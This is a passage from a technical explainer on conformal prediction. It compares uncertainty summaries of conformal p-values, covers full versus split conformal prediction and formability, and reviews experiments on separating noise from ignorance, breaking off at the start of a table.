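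The simplest summary is the credal set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two of its distributions. This is the most that their probabilities for one event can differ. Chau and colleagues prove that the diameter equals the second-largest p-value, which conformal researchers call unconfidence.

For any event, the gap between its highest and lowest allowed probabilities is its upper limit plus the upper limit of its complement, minus 1. Whichever of the two contains the top label has an upper limit of 1, so the gap equals the upper limit of the other. That limit is at most the runner-up's p-value, and equals it for the event "the label is the top label". For input B, one distribution in the credal set gives label 1 a probability of 1 and another gives it 0.40, so the diameter is 0.60.

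The diameter is also the highest error rate the credal set allows when a user predicts the top label. Caprio illustrates this with two inputs from a three-label problem, whose p-values are (1, 0.12, 0.08) and (1, 0.55, 0.08). Both get two-label sets at α = 0.10, but the worst-case error of predicting label 1 is 12 percent for the first input and 55 percent for the second.

**Generalised Hartley measure.** The Hartley measure of a set is the base-2 logarithm of its size, so one label gives 0 bits, two labels 1 bit and four labels 2 bits. Its generalised version averages this quantity over every error rate from 0 to 1. With the p-values sorted as π₁ ≥ π₂ ≥ … ≥ π_K and π_{K+1} set to 0, the formula is

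GH = Σⱼ (πⱼ − πⱼ₊₁) log₂ j.

The difference πⱼ − πⱼ₊₁ is the share of error rates at which the set has exactly j labels. Input A's set has one label at error rates of 0.10 and above, two labels between 0.01 and 0.10, and four below 0.01. Input A's Hartley measure is therefore 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11 bits. Input B's set has two labels between 0.04 and 0.60 and four below 0.04, which gives 0.56 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.64 bits.

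**Fuzziness** is the sum of all the p-values except the largest. It equals the average set size over all error rates, minus one. The average set size is 1.12 for input A and 1.68 for input B.

The usual epistemic measure for a credal set, the entropy gap, also applies here. It is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. The lowest is always zero, because the set includes the distribution that gives the top label a probability of 1. The highest entropy comes from the probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 for input A, and from 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02 for input B.

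| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Set size at α = 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Diameter | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Generalised Hartley (bits) | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Fuzziness | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Entropy gap (bits) | 0.53 | 1.24 |

All four summaries separate the two inputs, but they sometimes differ on which input in another pair is more uncertain. The diameter counts only the runner-up label, and fuzziness counts every competing label equally. The Hartley measure gives the label ranked j a weight of log₂(j/(j − 1)), which is 1 for the runner-up, 0.58 for the third label and smaller for each later label.

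The choice of summary matters when there are many labels. Suppose there are 1,000, and one input has a runner-up p-value of 0.10 and p-values of 0.04 for the other 998 labels. A second input has a runner-up p-value of 0.40 and p-values of 0.001 for the other 998. Both have two-label sets at α = 0.05. The second input is more uncertain by diameter (0.40 against 0.10), slightly less uncertain by the Hartley measure (0.41 bits against 0.46), and much less uncertain by fuzziness (1.4 against 40). So a user who replaces set size with one of these summaries no longer has to pick α, but must decide how much the unlikely labels should count.

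### Why the extra detail is not an epistemic component

In February 2026, Chau and colleagues presented the diameter and a related summary as measures of "epistemic predictive uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that arises because several predictive models are plausible. They followed a convention of credal-set theory, in which each distribution in the credal set represents noise and the spread of the set represents ignorance. They found that their measures usually worked better than set size for choosing which examples to label and which predictions to reject.

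Chau and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*. The revised version calls the quantity total conformal uncertainty and states that it does not separate the aleatoric and epistemic components. The interpretation of the credal set's spread changed for two main reasons, though the mathematics of the set did not require the change.

In split conformal prediction, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), because the test point counts towards its own p-value. With at least two labels, the diameter is therefore at least 1/(n + 1), or 0.01 for 99 calibration examples. This holds even for a perfect model on noise-free data, where neither kind of uncertainty remains, so a diameter above zero is not by itself evidence of ignorance. This minimum is the same for every input and does not depend on how much training data the model had. It becomes negligible as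 the calibration set grows.

**Noise.** The diameter can stay well above the floor even when a model has nothing left to learn. Suppose that at every input one label has a true probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the classifier reports exactly these probabilities. Under LAC, 80 percent of calibration scores are 0.2 and 20 percent are 0.8. With unlimited calibration data, the p-values are 1 and 0.20, so the diameter is 0.20, all of it aleatoric. An epistemic measure such as mutual information would be zero, because no other probabilities remain plausible.

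The diameter responds to model error. In the earlier example of a classifier that always gives its top label a probability of 0.8, the LAC p-value of the other label is the share of calibration examples on which the top label is wrong. The diameter is 0.05 if the top label is right 95 percent of the time and 0.30 if it is right 70 percent of the time. The diameter is more informative than a set that grows from one label to two, because it shows how unreliable the top label is. However, it mixes noise and model error just as set size does, only on a finer scale.

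#### Whether the credal set contains the truth

The February interpretation would be easier to defend if the credal set contained the true label probabilities. An ensemble's credal set is meant to contain them, although it may not. The set built from p-values can exclude them even when the classifier is perfect.

Suppose the label is certain for 90 percent of inputs and a fair coin toss for the other 10 percent, and the classifier reports the correct probabilities for all of them. Under LAC, the certain inputs have a score of 0 and the coin tosses have a score of 0.5. With plenty of calibration data, heads and tails each get a p-value of 0.10 at a coin toss, because 10 percent of calibration scores are at least 0.5. Step 2 then raises one of these p-values, say the one for heads, to 1. The credal set contains only distributions in which heads has a probability of at least 0.90, so the "worst-case"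 error of predicting heads is 10 percent. The actual error is 50 percent.

The diameter at such an input depends on how common coin tosses are, even if the coin and what anyone knows about it stay the same. The diameter would be 1 if all inputs were coin tosses and 0.01 if only 1 percent were.

This does not violate the conformal guarantees, which are averages over inputs. Chau and colleagues, following Cella and Martin, show that raising the largest p-value guarantees that the true label has at most probability α of falling in some event whose upper limit is α or less. In the example, tails has an upper limit of 0.10 at every coin toss and occurs at 5 percent of all inputs, so the guarantee holds even though 0.10 is not a valid limit for the coin tosses alone.

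Caprio describes the credal set as an "inferential (data-driven) imprecise predictive model" that does not generally represent anyone's degrees of belief. He adds that it differs in spirit from credal sets that express prior ignorance, although the mathematical object is the same.

#### No new information about the model

The argument about single probability vectors also applies to credal sets. The Swahili word "kichwa" and the fair coin had the same p-values under LAC and APS, so their credal sets are identical, and no summary of those sets can distinguish the word from the coin.

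In some cases, the p-values do not change the ranking given by the classifier's probabilities. Chau and colleagues show that under LAC the diameter is a step function of the classifier's second-highest probability, so it can turn two different probabilities into a tie but cannot reverse their order. They find something similar for SAPS, a score that uses the top label's probability but only the ranks of the other labels. Under SAPS, all the summaries depend only on the top probability and on random numbers that the score uses to spread out its values. Under LAC, the Hartley measure and fuzziness do use the rest of the probabilities, but these come from the same single model.

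The calibrated scale is still useful, because a diameter of 0.10 can be interpreted in terms of past errors, while a raw probability of 0.10 may not be. For the data test, though, the theory predicts that as training data accumulate, the diameter will settle at a level set by the noise and not fall to zero. Chau and colleagues also study this large-sample limit experimentally.

### Why intervals are a harder case

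For numerical predictions, Chau and colleagues already found in the February version that one of their measures took the same value for every input under the standard regression scores. The later version generalises this negative result into an impossibility theorem and corrects its scope.

With the absolute-residual score and 99 calibration residuals of different sizes, a forecast of 18 degrees gives a candidate temperature of 18 a p-value of 1. The p-value drops by 0.01 each time the candidate's distance from 18 exceeds the size of another calibration residual, until it reaches 0.01. A forecast of 30 degrees gives the same pattern of p-values, centred on 30. Dividing the residual by an estimated spread makes the pattern wider or narrower, but the p-value still takes every step from 1 down to 0.01.

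The theorem generalizes this to any score that, at every input, takes every value from the smallest calibration score upwards as the candidate outcome varies. Every p-value from 1/(n + 1) to 1 then occurs at every input. If one groups the outcomes that share a p-value and keeps only each group's probability, the credal set over the groups is the same for all inputs, so no fixed summary of it can distinguish one input from another. With 99 calibration scores, the diameter is always 0.99, the fuzziness 49.5 and the entropy gap 6.64 bits.

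The condition holds for absolute residuals and for residuals divided by a positive spread. It can fail for conformalised quantile regression, which trains a model to predict a lower and an upper bound and scores each outcome by how far it falls outside them, with negative scores for outcomes inside. Suppose the smallest calibration score is −5, from an outcome midway between bounds 10 units apart. At a test input whose bounds are 4 units apart, no candidate can score below −2. The highest p-values then never occur there, and the theorem doesn't apply. The February version listed this method's score among those for which the measure is constant.

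The condition can also fail when the score comes from a Bayesian model's predicted density. A spread-out density has a low peak, so even the best candidate may score worse than some calibration examples did. Epistemic uncertainty could therefore affect the p-values, since a Bayesian prediction is more spread out where data are scarce. But noise in the outcome also spreads out the density. The theorem also does not cover methods that recompute the calibration scores for each candidate outcome, such as the full conformal version of Bayesian prediction that Fong and Holmes published in 2021.

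#### What the theorem leaves open

Grouping outcomes by p-value discards their location and spacing, which can differ between inputs. Suppose there is a single calibration score of 1, and the model predicts 0 at one input and 3 at another. The distribution that puts all its probability on 0 is in the credal set at the first input but not at the second. The February version argued that identical staircases give identical credal sets, which is true only after the grouping.

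Interval width is the most familiar quantity that the grouping discards. Chau and colleagues show that when the score divides residuals by an estimated spread w(x), the credal set over actual outcomes is a copy of one reference set, shifted and stretched by a factor of w(x). Summaries that change with stretching can therefore vary between inputs. They give one that equals 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, 2w) with a single calibration score of 1, so it is 0.6 when w is 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when w is 0.5 or more.

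As with interval width itself, all of this variation comes from w(x), and the conformal step contributes the same staircase at every input.

The summaries for labels do not work unchanged for real-valued outcomes either. The diameter is 1 for every input, because several outcomes near the prediction have a p-value of 1, and two distributions can each put all their probability on a different one of them. The interval width averaged over all error rates is infinite, because the interval covers the whole number line when α is below 1/(n + 1). A finite average requires a further choice, such as a range of possible outcomes or a cap on the width.

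### Caprio's conjecture about the level and the score

Caprio proposes that an analyst's choices of error rate and nonconformity score tend to affect the reducible (epistemic) part of the uncertainty, because they shrink or enlarge the set of admissible distributions. The irreducible (aleatoric) part belongs to the process that generates the data. He calls this a "working intuition" and treats it as "interpretative rather than universal", since an exact separation would need further assumptions and a chosen measure of uncertainty.

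Caprio neither proves the conjecture nor tests it experimentally. Chau and colleagues compare four nonconformity scores in the later version of their paper, but they measure how well the summaries rank errors and detect unfamiliar inputs, which does not test the conjecture.

The part about the error rate fits poorly with Caprio's own result. In his two-stage account, the data and the score determine the credal set (the set of admissible distributions) before α is used. Changing α from 0.05 to 0.20 therefore changes the prediction set but not the credal set.

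The score does change the credal set, so that part of the conjecture is more plausible. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose every input is a fair coin toss, the classifier correctly gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and there are unlimited calibration data. There is nothing left to learn, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The diameter nevertheless depends on the score:

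| Score | p-value of heads | p-value of tails | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| APS, with heads ranked first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| APS with random smoothing, on average | 1 (after raising) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(Random smoothing subtracts a random fraction of the label's own probability from its APS score.)

Switching from LAC to smoothed APS reduces the average diameter by three quarters, but the coin is as unpredictable as before and nobody knows more about it. The part of the diameter that depends on the score is therefore reducible only in the sense that a different procedure gives a smaller number.

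## Controlled experiments: changing noise and data supply separately

The theory predicts that set size and the summaries of conformal p-values mix noise with ignorance, and that refitting the model can separate the two. Synthetic data are better than real data for testing this, because researchers choose the rule that produces the labels and can therefore calculate the noise at every input. They also choose the number of training examples. In a real dataset, nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about a particular photograph or patient is noise.

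### What a synthetic study can settle

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) requires an estimate of one kind of uncertainty to rise and fall with that kind (consistency) and not respond to the other (orthogonality). Consistency alone doesn't show that an estimate separates the two. Total uncertainty, for example, rises with both noise and ignorance, so it passes a consistency check for either.

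Interval width passes the same checks. Suppose a model always predicts the average of its training outcomes, the noise is normal and coverage is 90 percent. With noise of standard deviation 1, the interval is about 3.7 wide after 4 training outcomes and 3.3 wide after 100. With noise of standard deviation 2, the widths are about 7.4 and 6.6. Width depends on both the noise and the model's ignorance from limited data, so a study that varied only one of these would show width tracking that one.

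De Jong and colleagues therefore ran both experiments on the same methods, ensembles and other techniques that give several predictions per input. They retrained the models on between 1 and 100 percent of the training data, and separately shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the labels. With the better methods, the epistemic estimate fell as the data grew. The aleatoric estimate should have stayed level but usually rose, as it did for the coin that nobody had seen tossed. An ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came closest to separating the two. Its epistemic estimate met both requirements, but its aleatoric estimate failed on orthogonality.

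A synthetic study cannot show how much noise or ignorance a real dataset contains. Its task also tends to be easy, because researchers often pick a model family that includes the true rule. A success therefore shows only that a method can work. A failure is stronger evidence, because a method that fails on a small problem with a known answer is unlikely to do better on photographs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reports such a failure for networks that learn to output a distribution over probabilities. Compared with a known reference distribution, the networks' epistemic uncertainty was arbitrary, and it depended on the strength of regularisation, a training setting, at a range of sample sizes.

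A study can separate the two sources of uncertainty in its data and still not test whether interval width distinguishes them. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses two artificial time series. In one, all the data follow the same wave, with noise that varies along it. In the other, the model trains and calibrates on a clean wave and is tested on data from a different distribution. The paper predicts that on the shifted series, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off, will give narrower intervals than quantile regression. Narrow intervals are efficient, but they should be wide there if width is meant to signal the model's ignorance.

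### More data, same noise

Chau and colleagues ran the data test on their summaries of the p-values. They generated three-class data in which the input does not fully determine the label, and fitted a classifier from the same family as the true rule, with LAC scores. They then increased the data in three ways:

- They gave the classifier the true probabilities and enlarged only the calibration set.
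- They enlarged only the training set and calibrated on 200,000 examples, which is close to unlimited calibration data.
- They enlarged both sets together.

They repeated this 40 times and averaged over 3,000 test inputs. The table compares the results at 30,000 training and 30,000 calibration examples with the limit, which they computed from the true probabilities and 200,000 calibration examples.

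| Summary | 30,000 of each | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 0.1625 | 0.1629 |
| Generalised Hartley (bits) | 0.1881 | 0.1886 |
| Entropy gap (bits) | 0.6740 | 0.6753 |

All three summaries settled at a positive level. With this much data there is almost nothing left to learn, so an epistemic measure such as mutual information would be close to zero. The finite calibration set does not explain the positive level, since the floor of 1/(n + 1) is only about 0.00003 here.

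The diameter equals the share of error rates at which the set contains more than one label. A diameter of 0.16, the average even for a nearly perfect classifier, means that the set contains more than one label at 16 percent of all possible error rates.

Chau and colleagues then made the labels less random without changing the inputs. The summaries fell as the noise fell, and they were exactly zero when each input had only one possible label. In that case the ideal classifier gives every true label a probability of 1, so every calibration score is 0. Each wrong label scores 1, which is higher than every calibration score, so its p-value is 0.

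The experiment confirms that the summaries respond to noise that no amount of data removes. The result can be attributed to noise because the classifier's model family included the true rule. Otherwise, the summaries would still have levelled off, but at a level that reflected model error as well as noise, and more data of the same kind would not have separated the two.

### Full conformal prediction and the gap from split

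Those summaries all come from a single fitted model. Full conformal prediction fits many, and works as follows:

1. Give the test input one candidate label.
2. Train the model on the calibration examples and the test input together, treating the candidate label as if it were true. The model can start from scratch or from an earlier version.
3. Score the calibration examples with this refitted model and compute the threshold from their scores.
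4. Score the test input with its candidate label, and admit the label if its score passes the threshold.
5. Start again for every other candidate label.

The coverage guarantee still holds because, when the candidate label is the true one, training uses the test example in exactly the same way as each calibration example. The test example's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores.

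Split conformal prediction divides its labelled data between training and calibration. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that a larger training share improves the model and narrows the intervals, but leaves less data for calibration, which makes their width more variable. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both purposes, which could make its sets smaller, but Lei and co-authors found in 2018 that the two methods often give very similar intervals, and recommended the split version because it is faster. Other researchers have found that full conformal sets are sometimes larger.

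Zargarbashi and colleagues explain why by following one candidate label through three models. Split conformal prediction uses the base model. The updated model is also trained on the calibration data, and the refitted model is trained on the calibration data plus the test input paired with the candidate label.

With LAC scores, a label enters the set when its probability is at least some threshold. Call the difference between its probability and the threshold its margin, so that a label enters when its margin is zero or more. Then

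full margin = split margin + gain from extra data + formability − threshold movement.

The gain is the change in the margin from the base model to the updated model. Formability is the rise in the candidate's probability from the updated model to the refitted one, and the threshold movement is the rise in the threshold over the same step. The figures below are invented and are for a wrong label at two inputs, one far from any calibration data and the other with many calibration examples nearby.

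| | Few examples nearby | Many examples nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Split margin | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gain from extra data | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Formability | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Threshold movement (subtracted) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Full margin | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| In the split set? | no | no |
| In the full set? | yes | no |

The extra data made the wrong label less likely at both inputs, as expected from a better model. Where few examples are nearby, however, the model can fit whatever label the refit gives it, so the wrong label enters the full conformal set.

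The gap between full and split set size is the number of labels these changes add minus the number they remove. Better training usually removes wrong labels and formability adds them, so the gap can be positive or negative.

### Why formability measures ignorance

For a Bayesian model, the equality between a label's variance and its probability times its formability has a short proof. Let p be the probability that one plausible model gives to the candidate label at the test input. It differs from model to model, and its average w is the label's predicted probability. The steps are:

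1. Suppose the model now observes the candidate label at the test input. By Bayes' rule, each plausible model's weight is multiplied by p/w, so models that expected the label gain weight.
2. Under the new weights, the average of p is E[p × p/w] = E[p²]/w, where E means the average under the old weights.
3. Formability Φ is the new average minus the old one, so Φ = E[p²]/w − w = (E[p²] − w²)/w.
4. E[p²] − w² is the variance of p, so the variance equals w × Φ.

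If all plausible models give the same p, the variance is zero and one more observation does not change the forecast. If their values differ, the observation shifts weight toward the models that gave it higher probability, and the forecast changes.

Formability can't be negative, because variances and probabilities can't be. It also can't exceed 1 − w, because a label's probability can't exceed 1.

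A similar argument applies to the threshold. Conditioning the model on the candidate label changes the true-label probability of each calibration example by its covariance with p, divided by w. The threshold therefore moves only if the plausible models that give the candidate a higher probability also tend to give the true labels of calibration examples higher, or lower, probabilities. For a test input far from all the calibration data, this correlation is weak and the threshold hardly moves.

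### Two coins with the same forecast

Beta distributions describe beliefs about a coin's chance of landing heads. The belief is Beta(1,1) for a coin nobody has seen tossed and Beta(50,50) after 49 heads and 49 tails.

| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for heads, w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of p² | 1/3 | 0.2525 |
| Forecast after one more head | 2/3 | 51/101 ≈ 0.505 |
| Formability, Φ | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | about 0.005 |
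| Variance, w × Φ | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | about 0.0025 |

Both coins get the same split set under LAC, but their formability differs by a factor of about 34.

Formability must be multiplied by the factor w to give a variance. For a third coin, the belief after 89 heads and 9 tails is Beta(90,10). One more head raises the forecast for heads from 0.900 to 0.901, while one more tail raises the forecast for tails from 0.100 to 0.109. Formability is nine times as large for tails, but the variance is 0.0009 for both labels because the two probabilities add up to 1.

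The third coin also shows that experimenters cannot vary noise and ignorance completely independently. The observer has seen 98 tosses of this lopsided coin, as many as of the balanced Beta(50,50) coin, but the posterior variance is 0.0009 for the lopsided coin and 0.0025 for the balanced one. Each observation of a noisier outcome gives less information, so adding label noise at a fixed sample size also adds some ignorance.

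### Moving the classes together

In the experiment where Zargarbashi and colleagues moved the classes together, each of the three classes was a cluster of points in two dimensions. They trained a small classifier on three examples per class and then updated it on 42 calibration examples. Because they chose the clusters, they could calculate a noise index for every location. The index is 1 where all three labels are equally likely, 0.5 where two are, and 0 where the label is certain.

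As the clusters moved from 8 units apart until they coincided, the density of labelled examples at the central test point rose from 0.002 to 0.046. The average entropy of the classifier's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.82 and 0.92. The formability variance (w × Φ summed over the labels) fell from 0.276 to 0.061, with a decrease in each of five random draws of the data.

Noise rises in the dataset as a whole, but the noise index at the centre was at least 0.976 throughout, because the centre is about equally far from all three clusters whatever the distance between them. The entropy should therefore have stayed flat, as it did. This strengthens the result, because noise at the test point was almost constant and only the data supply changed.

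Set size would behave quite differently at the centre. An ideal classifier that outputs the true probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty. When the clusters are 8 units apart, it gives nearly every calibration example's true label a probability close to 1, so the LAC threshold is far above one third and the set at the centre is empty. When the clusters coincide, every label has a probability of one third everywhere, so the set at the centre contains all three. The set grows from zero labels to three because the threshold depends on noise elsewhere, even though neither the noise nor the epistemic uncertainty at the centre has changed.

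Zargarbashi and colleagues also kept the clusters 4 units apart and instead moved the test point along two paths. One went through the middle of a cluster and out the other side, and the other went between two clusters and away from all the data.

| Location of the test point | Noise index | Entropy | Formability variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the three clusters | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Middle of one cluster | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
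| Midway between two clusters | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Far beyond the single cluster | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Far beyond the midpoint | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

In this small version of the contrast test, entropy is almost the same at the centre, where the label is random, as it is far beyond the single cluster, where the label is certain but the model has no data. The formability variance is more than twice as high far from the cluster as at the centre.

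Both measures take the same values in the last two rows, although the label is certain in one and has 50/50 odds in the other. Formability can show that epistemic uncertainty is high, but where there are no data, nothing in the model's output can show how noisy the outcome is.

In a companion experiment, the researchers computed the conformal sets at two test points. At the one inside a cluster, each wrong label had a formability of at most 0.13. At the one away from all the calibration examples, every label had a formability of about 0.3 to 0.4, the threshold barely moved, and the full set included all three labels.

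### Regression with sparse and dense regions

Zargarbashi and colleagues checked their theory on linear regression, where Bayesian updating can be done exactly. The outcome is a wavy function of one input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere, so only the data supply varies. The model first trains on 40 examples from the left of the input range. Most of the 60 calibration examples lie near the middle.

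At a test input in the sparse region, formability reached 0.24 and the threshold moved by at most 0.03. In the dense region, formability never exceeded 0.02. These figures are not comparable with those for labels, because the score here is a probability density, which can be at most 0.8. Full sets were narrower than split sets overall, especially in the dense region. In the sparse region, full sets were wider than those from a model trained only on the calibration data.

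The calculated variance matched w × Φ to about 15 decimal places. This confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but it provides little evidence about neural networks.

### Full against split sets on real data

For real data, the researchers used CoraML, a network of scientific papers to be sorted by subject, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the number of calibration examples, training examples and features per input. Both conformal methods reached the target of 90 percent coverage throughout.

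With few calibration examples and all the features, full conformal prediction gave larger sets than split conformal prediction. The gap shrank with more calibration examples, and eventually full conformal prediction gave the smaller sets. This reversal was clearer on CIFAR-10, a difference the researchers attribute to its larger training set. With more training data, extra calibration examples also made less difference.

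Reducing the number of features also closed the gap. The researchers compressed CoraML's 2,879 features to as few as 8 and CIFAR-10's 512 to as few as 16. They attribute the result to the model having less freedom to fit a candidate label. But compression also discards information, so some of what the model could have learned from the full features counts as noise. Compression therefore changes noise as well as ignorance, while changing the sample size comes closer to changing ignorance alone.

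The updated model trains on the calibration data but not on the test input. Its sets are small but not valid, because it scores calibration examples it has already seen. Coverage was about 57 percent on CoraML with 50 calibration examples and about 49 percent on CIFAR-10 with 100. The full conformal sets approached the size of the updated model's sets as calibration data grew, which fits the theory that formability fades. The gap in size between full and split conformal sets therefore need not shrink to zero when ignorance vanishes, because the benefit of the extra training data can remain.

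The size gap also depends on the choice of score. When Zargarbashi and colleagues applied APS to the same refitted models, split sets were smaller at every combination of training and calibration size, and the gap covered a range about two and a half times as wide. Because the models were identical, their epistemic uncertainty was unchanged, and a measure of it should not depend on which score the user picks.

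### Costs and blind spots

Testing 300 photographs with ten possible labels takes 3,000 refits for each calibration set, one for every pairing of photograph and label. Zargarbashi and colleagues kept this manageable on images by freezing a large pretrained network and refitting only a small classifier on top of it. For language models, they replaced each refit with a single approximate update, which they suspect made the estimates less accurate.

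Refitting a neural network normally finds one best solution, but the proof requires a Bayesian average over all plausible solutions. Suppose two solutions fit the data well. The better one gives a label a probability of 0.1 at the test input, and the second gives it 0.9. Adding the test input with that label to the training data makes the second solution 9 times more plausible relative to the first. If the second solution was originally 7 times less plausible, the refit switches to it, and the estimate is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, close to the true variance of 0.07. If it was 20 times less plausible, the refit does not switch, and the estimate is zero although the true variance is 0.03.

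The method still has an advantage over the Laplace approximation, which needs less computation and fits a bell curve around the best solution. That curve contains no information about a distant competing solution, so the approximation would miss the disagreement in both cases.

A more basic problem is that variance across plausible models is only part of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that it leaves out bias, the systematic error that all the plausible models share. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of networks smoothed over the oscillations. On the left, its epistemic estimate stayed low and its aleatoric estimate was too high, because the networks fitted their own error as noise.

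Formability estimates the same variance, so it has the same gap. Suppose a model assumes that all coins share one bias and has seen 49 heads and 49 tails from one coin. Its formability for a second, untossed coin is also 0.005. The assumption reduces disagreement between plausible models without adding any knowledge about the second coin.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues that second-order models can be trusted locally if their epistemic uncertainty is calibrated. But it also proves that the spread of such a model cannot encode bias. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often epistemic uncertainty is calibrated, and a synthetic study cannot settle that if its model family contains the true rule.

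Overconfidence also limits formability. The classifiers in the cluster experiment give nearly equal probabilities far from the data because of the features they use, so formability can be large there. EfficientNet gave a wrong label a probability of 0.88. A refit could raise that label's probability by at most 0.12, and the formability variance for the photograph could not exceed 0.23, however high the epistemic uncertainty was.

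#### From a continuous quantity to a count of labels

*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* notes that ordinary set sizes capture small differences poorly when there are few classes. The gap between full and split set sizes has the same weakness, because a label's formability affects the gap only if it moves the label across the threshold.

The two coins show how much information this loses. Suppose the calibration examples are unrelated to either coin, so neither the extra data nor the refit changes the threshold.

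| Probability needed to enter the set | Split set, either coin | Full set, Beta(1,1) | Full set, Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 labels | 2 labels | 2 labels |
| 0.55 | 0 labels | 2 labels | 0 labels |
| 0.70 | 0 labels | 0 labels | 0 labels |

The size gap separates the coins only if the threshold lies between about 0.505 and 0.667, whereas formability separates them at any threshold. The researchers found that the size gap ranked errors poorly in tests on graphs, images and language, and they recommend using the formability variance directly.

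## Comparison with human labels: whether set size tracks ambiguity in the data

Set size may measure noise even if it does not measure ignorance. One way to check is to use images that several people have labelled. If half the labellers see a cat and half see a dog, the image is probably ambiguous, and its prediction set should be larger than that of an image on which everyone agrees. A theorem linking set size to noise gives some reason to expect this.

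### What the entropy bound guarantees

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, use the sizes of prediction sets to bound the noise in a dataset. Their measure of noise is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). This is the entropy of the true label probabilities at each input, averaged over inputs. With K possible labels and an error rate α below one half, their simplest bound is

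H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log₂(K − |C|) given a miss] + (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · E[log₂|C| given a hit].

Here |C| is the set size, E is an average, and h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α. A hit means that the set contains the true label. The proof has four steps:

1. Ask whether the set contains the true label. The answer has an entropy of at most h(α), because misses have a probability of at most α.
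2. After a hit, the label is one of |C| labels, so the remaining entropy is at most log₂|C|.
3. After a miss, it is one of the other K − |C| labels, so the remaining entropy is at most log₂(K − |C|).
4. Weight these two limits by the highest rates of hits and misses that the conformal guarantee allows.

The guarantee in step 4 is marginal coverage, so the bound applies to the average entropy across inputs, not to the entropy of each input. Suppose there are ten labels, every set contains one label, and coverage is 90 percent. With plenty of calibration data, the bound is 0.79 bits. This can happen if the label is certain and correctly predicted for eight of every nine inputs and uniformly random for the ninth. The average entropy is then 0.37 bits, which is within the bound. But the random inputs have 3.32 bits each, the maximum for ten labels, and their sets also contain only one label.

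The bound is also only an upper limit on noise, so small sets rule out a high average level of noise, but large sets don't prove that there is any noise. If a classifier returns nine of the ten labels at random, the bound is 3.32 bits, which any ten-label dataset satisfies, including one without noise.

The theorem also implies that sets must be large on average when the labels are noisy enough. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the average of log₂|C| (counting empty sets as zero) must be at least H(Y|X) − 0.80, where H(Y|X) is the average noise in bits. The bound therefore puts no constraint on set size when the average noise is below 0.8 bits.

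Correia and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check how far the bound lies above the true entropy, because the true entropy is hard to estimate. Their experiments show that the gap can vary widely. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with several training objectives. At 99 percent coverage, the average LAC set had 14.6 labels under the best objective and 66.5 under the worst, although the noise in the photographs was the same.

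This makes the bound more useful for comparing methods than for comparing inputs. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses it to compare methods, arguing that if two scores have similar error rates, the one with smaller sets gives a tighter bound on the remaining uncertainty.

Karimi and Samavi (2023), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, earlier tried to turn a single set's size into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Their baseline for a set of m labels is (m + α − 1)/K. They count a set that misses the true label as complete uncertainty and use the coverage guarantee to bound the score. With ten labels, α = 0.1 and 999 calibration examples, a one-label set scores between 0.108 and 0.109, a two-label set scores between 0.198 and 0.199, and an empty set scores 1.

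The limits are narrow only because the calibration set is large. Karimi and Samavi describe their baseline as heuristic, apply the average coverage rate to a single input, and report no test on data. Except for empty sets, their score ranks inputs exactly as set size does, so it adds no information about where the uncertainty comes from.

### Eight networks and four annotated datasets

Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, used four image datasets with several human labels per image to test whether ambiguous images get larger conformal sets.

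| Dataset | Images | Classes | Annotators | Images with two or more distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | small photographs | 10 | about 50 per image | 56.2% |
| MLRSNet | aerial scenes | 46 | 50 | 97.2% |
| FER+ | facial expressions | 7 | about 9 per image | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | photographs | 1,000 | 5 per image | 15.8% |

They trained eight standard image networks from scratch and built sets with LAC, APS and RAPS. RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) is APS with a penalty for labels far down the ranking. They added 0.1 to a label's score for each rank below the top label, which makes it harder for unlikely labels to enter the set.

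They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between set size and the number of distinct labels people gave each image. A value of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also correlated set size with softmax entropy, the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. The table gives averages over the eight networks.

| Dataset | Human labels: LAC | APS | RAPS | Softmax entropy: LAC | APS | RAPS |
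|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
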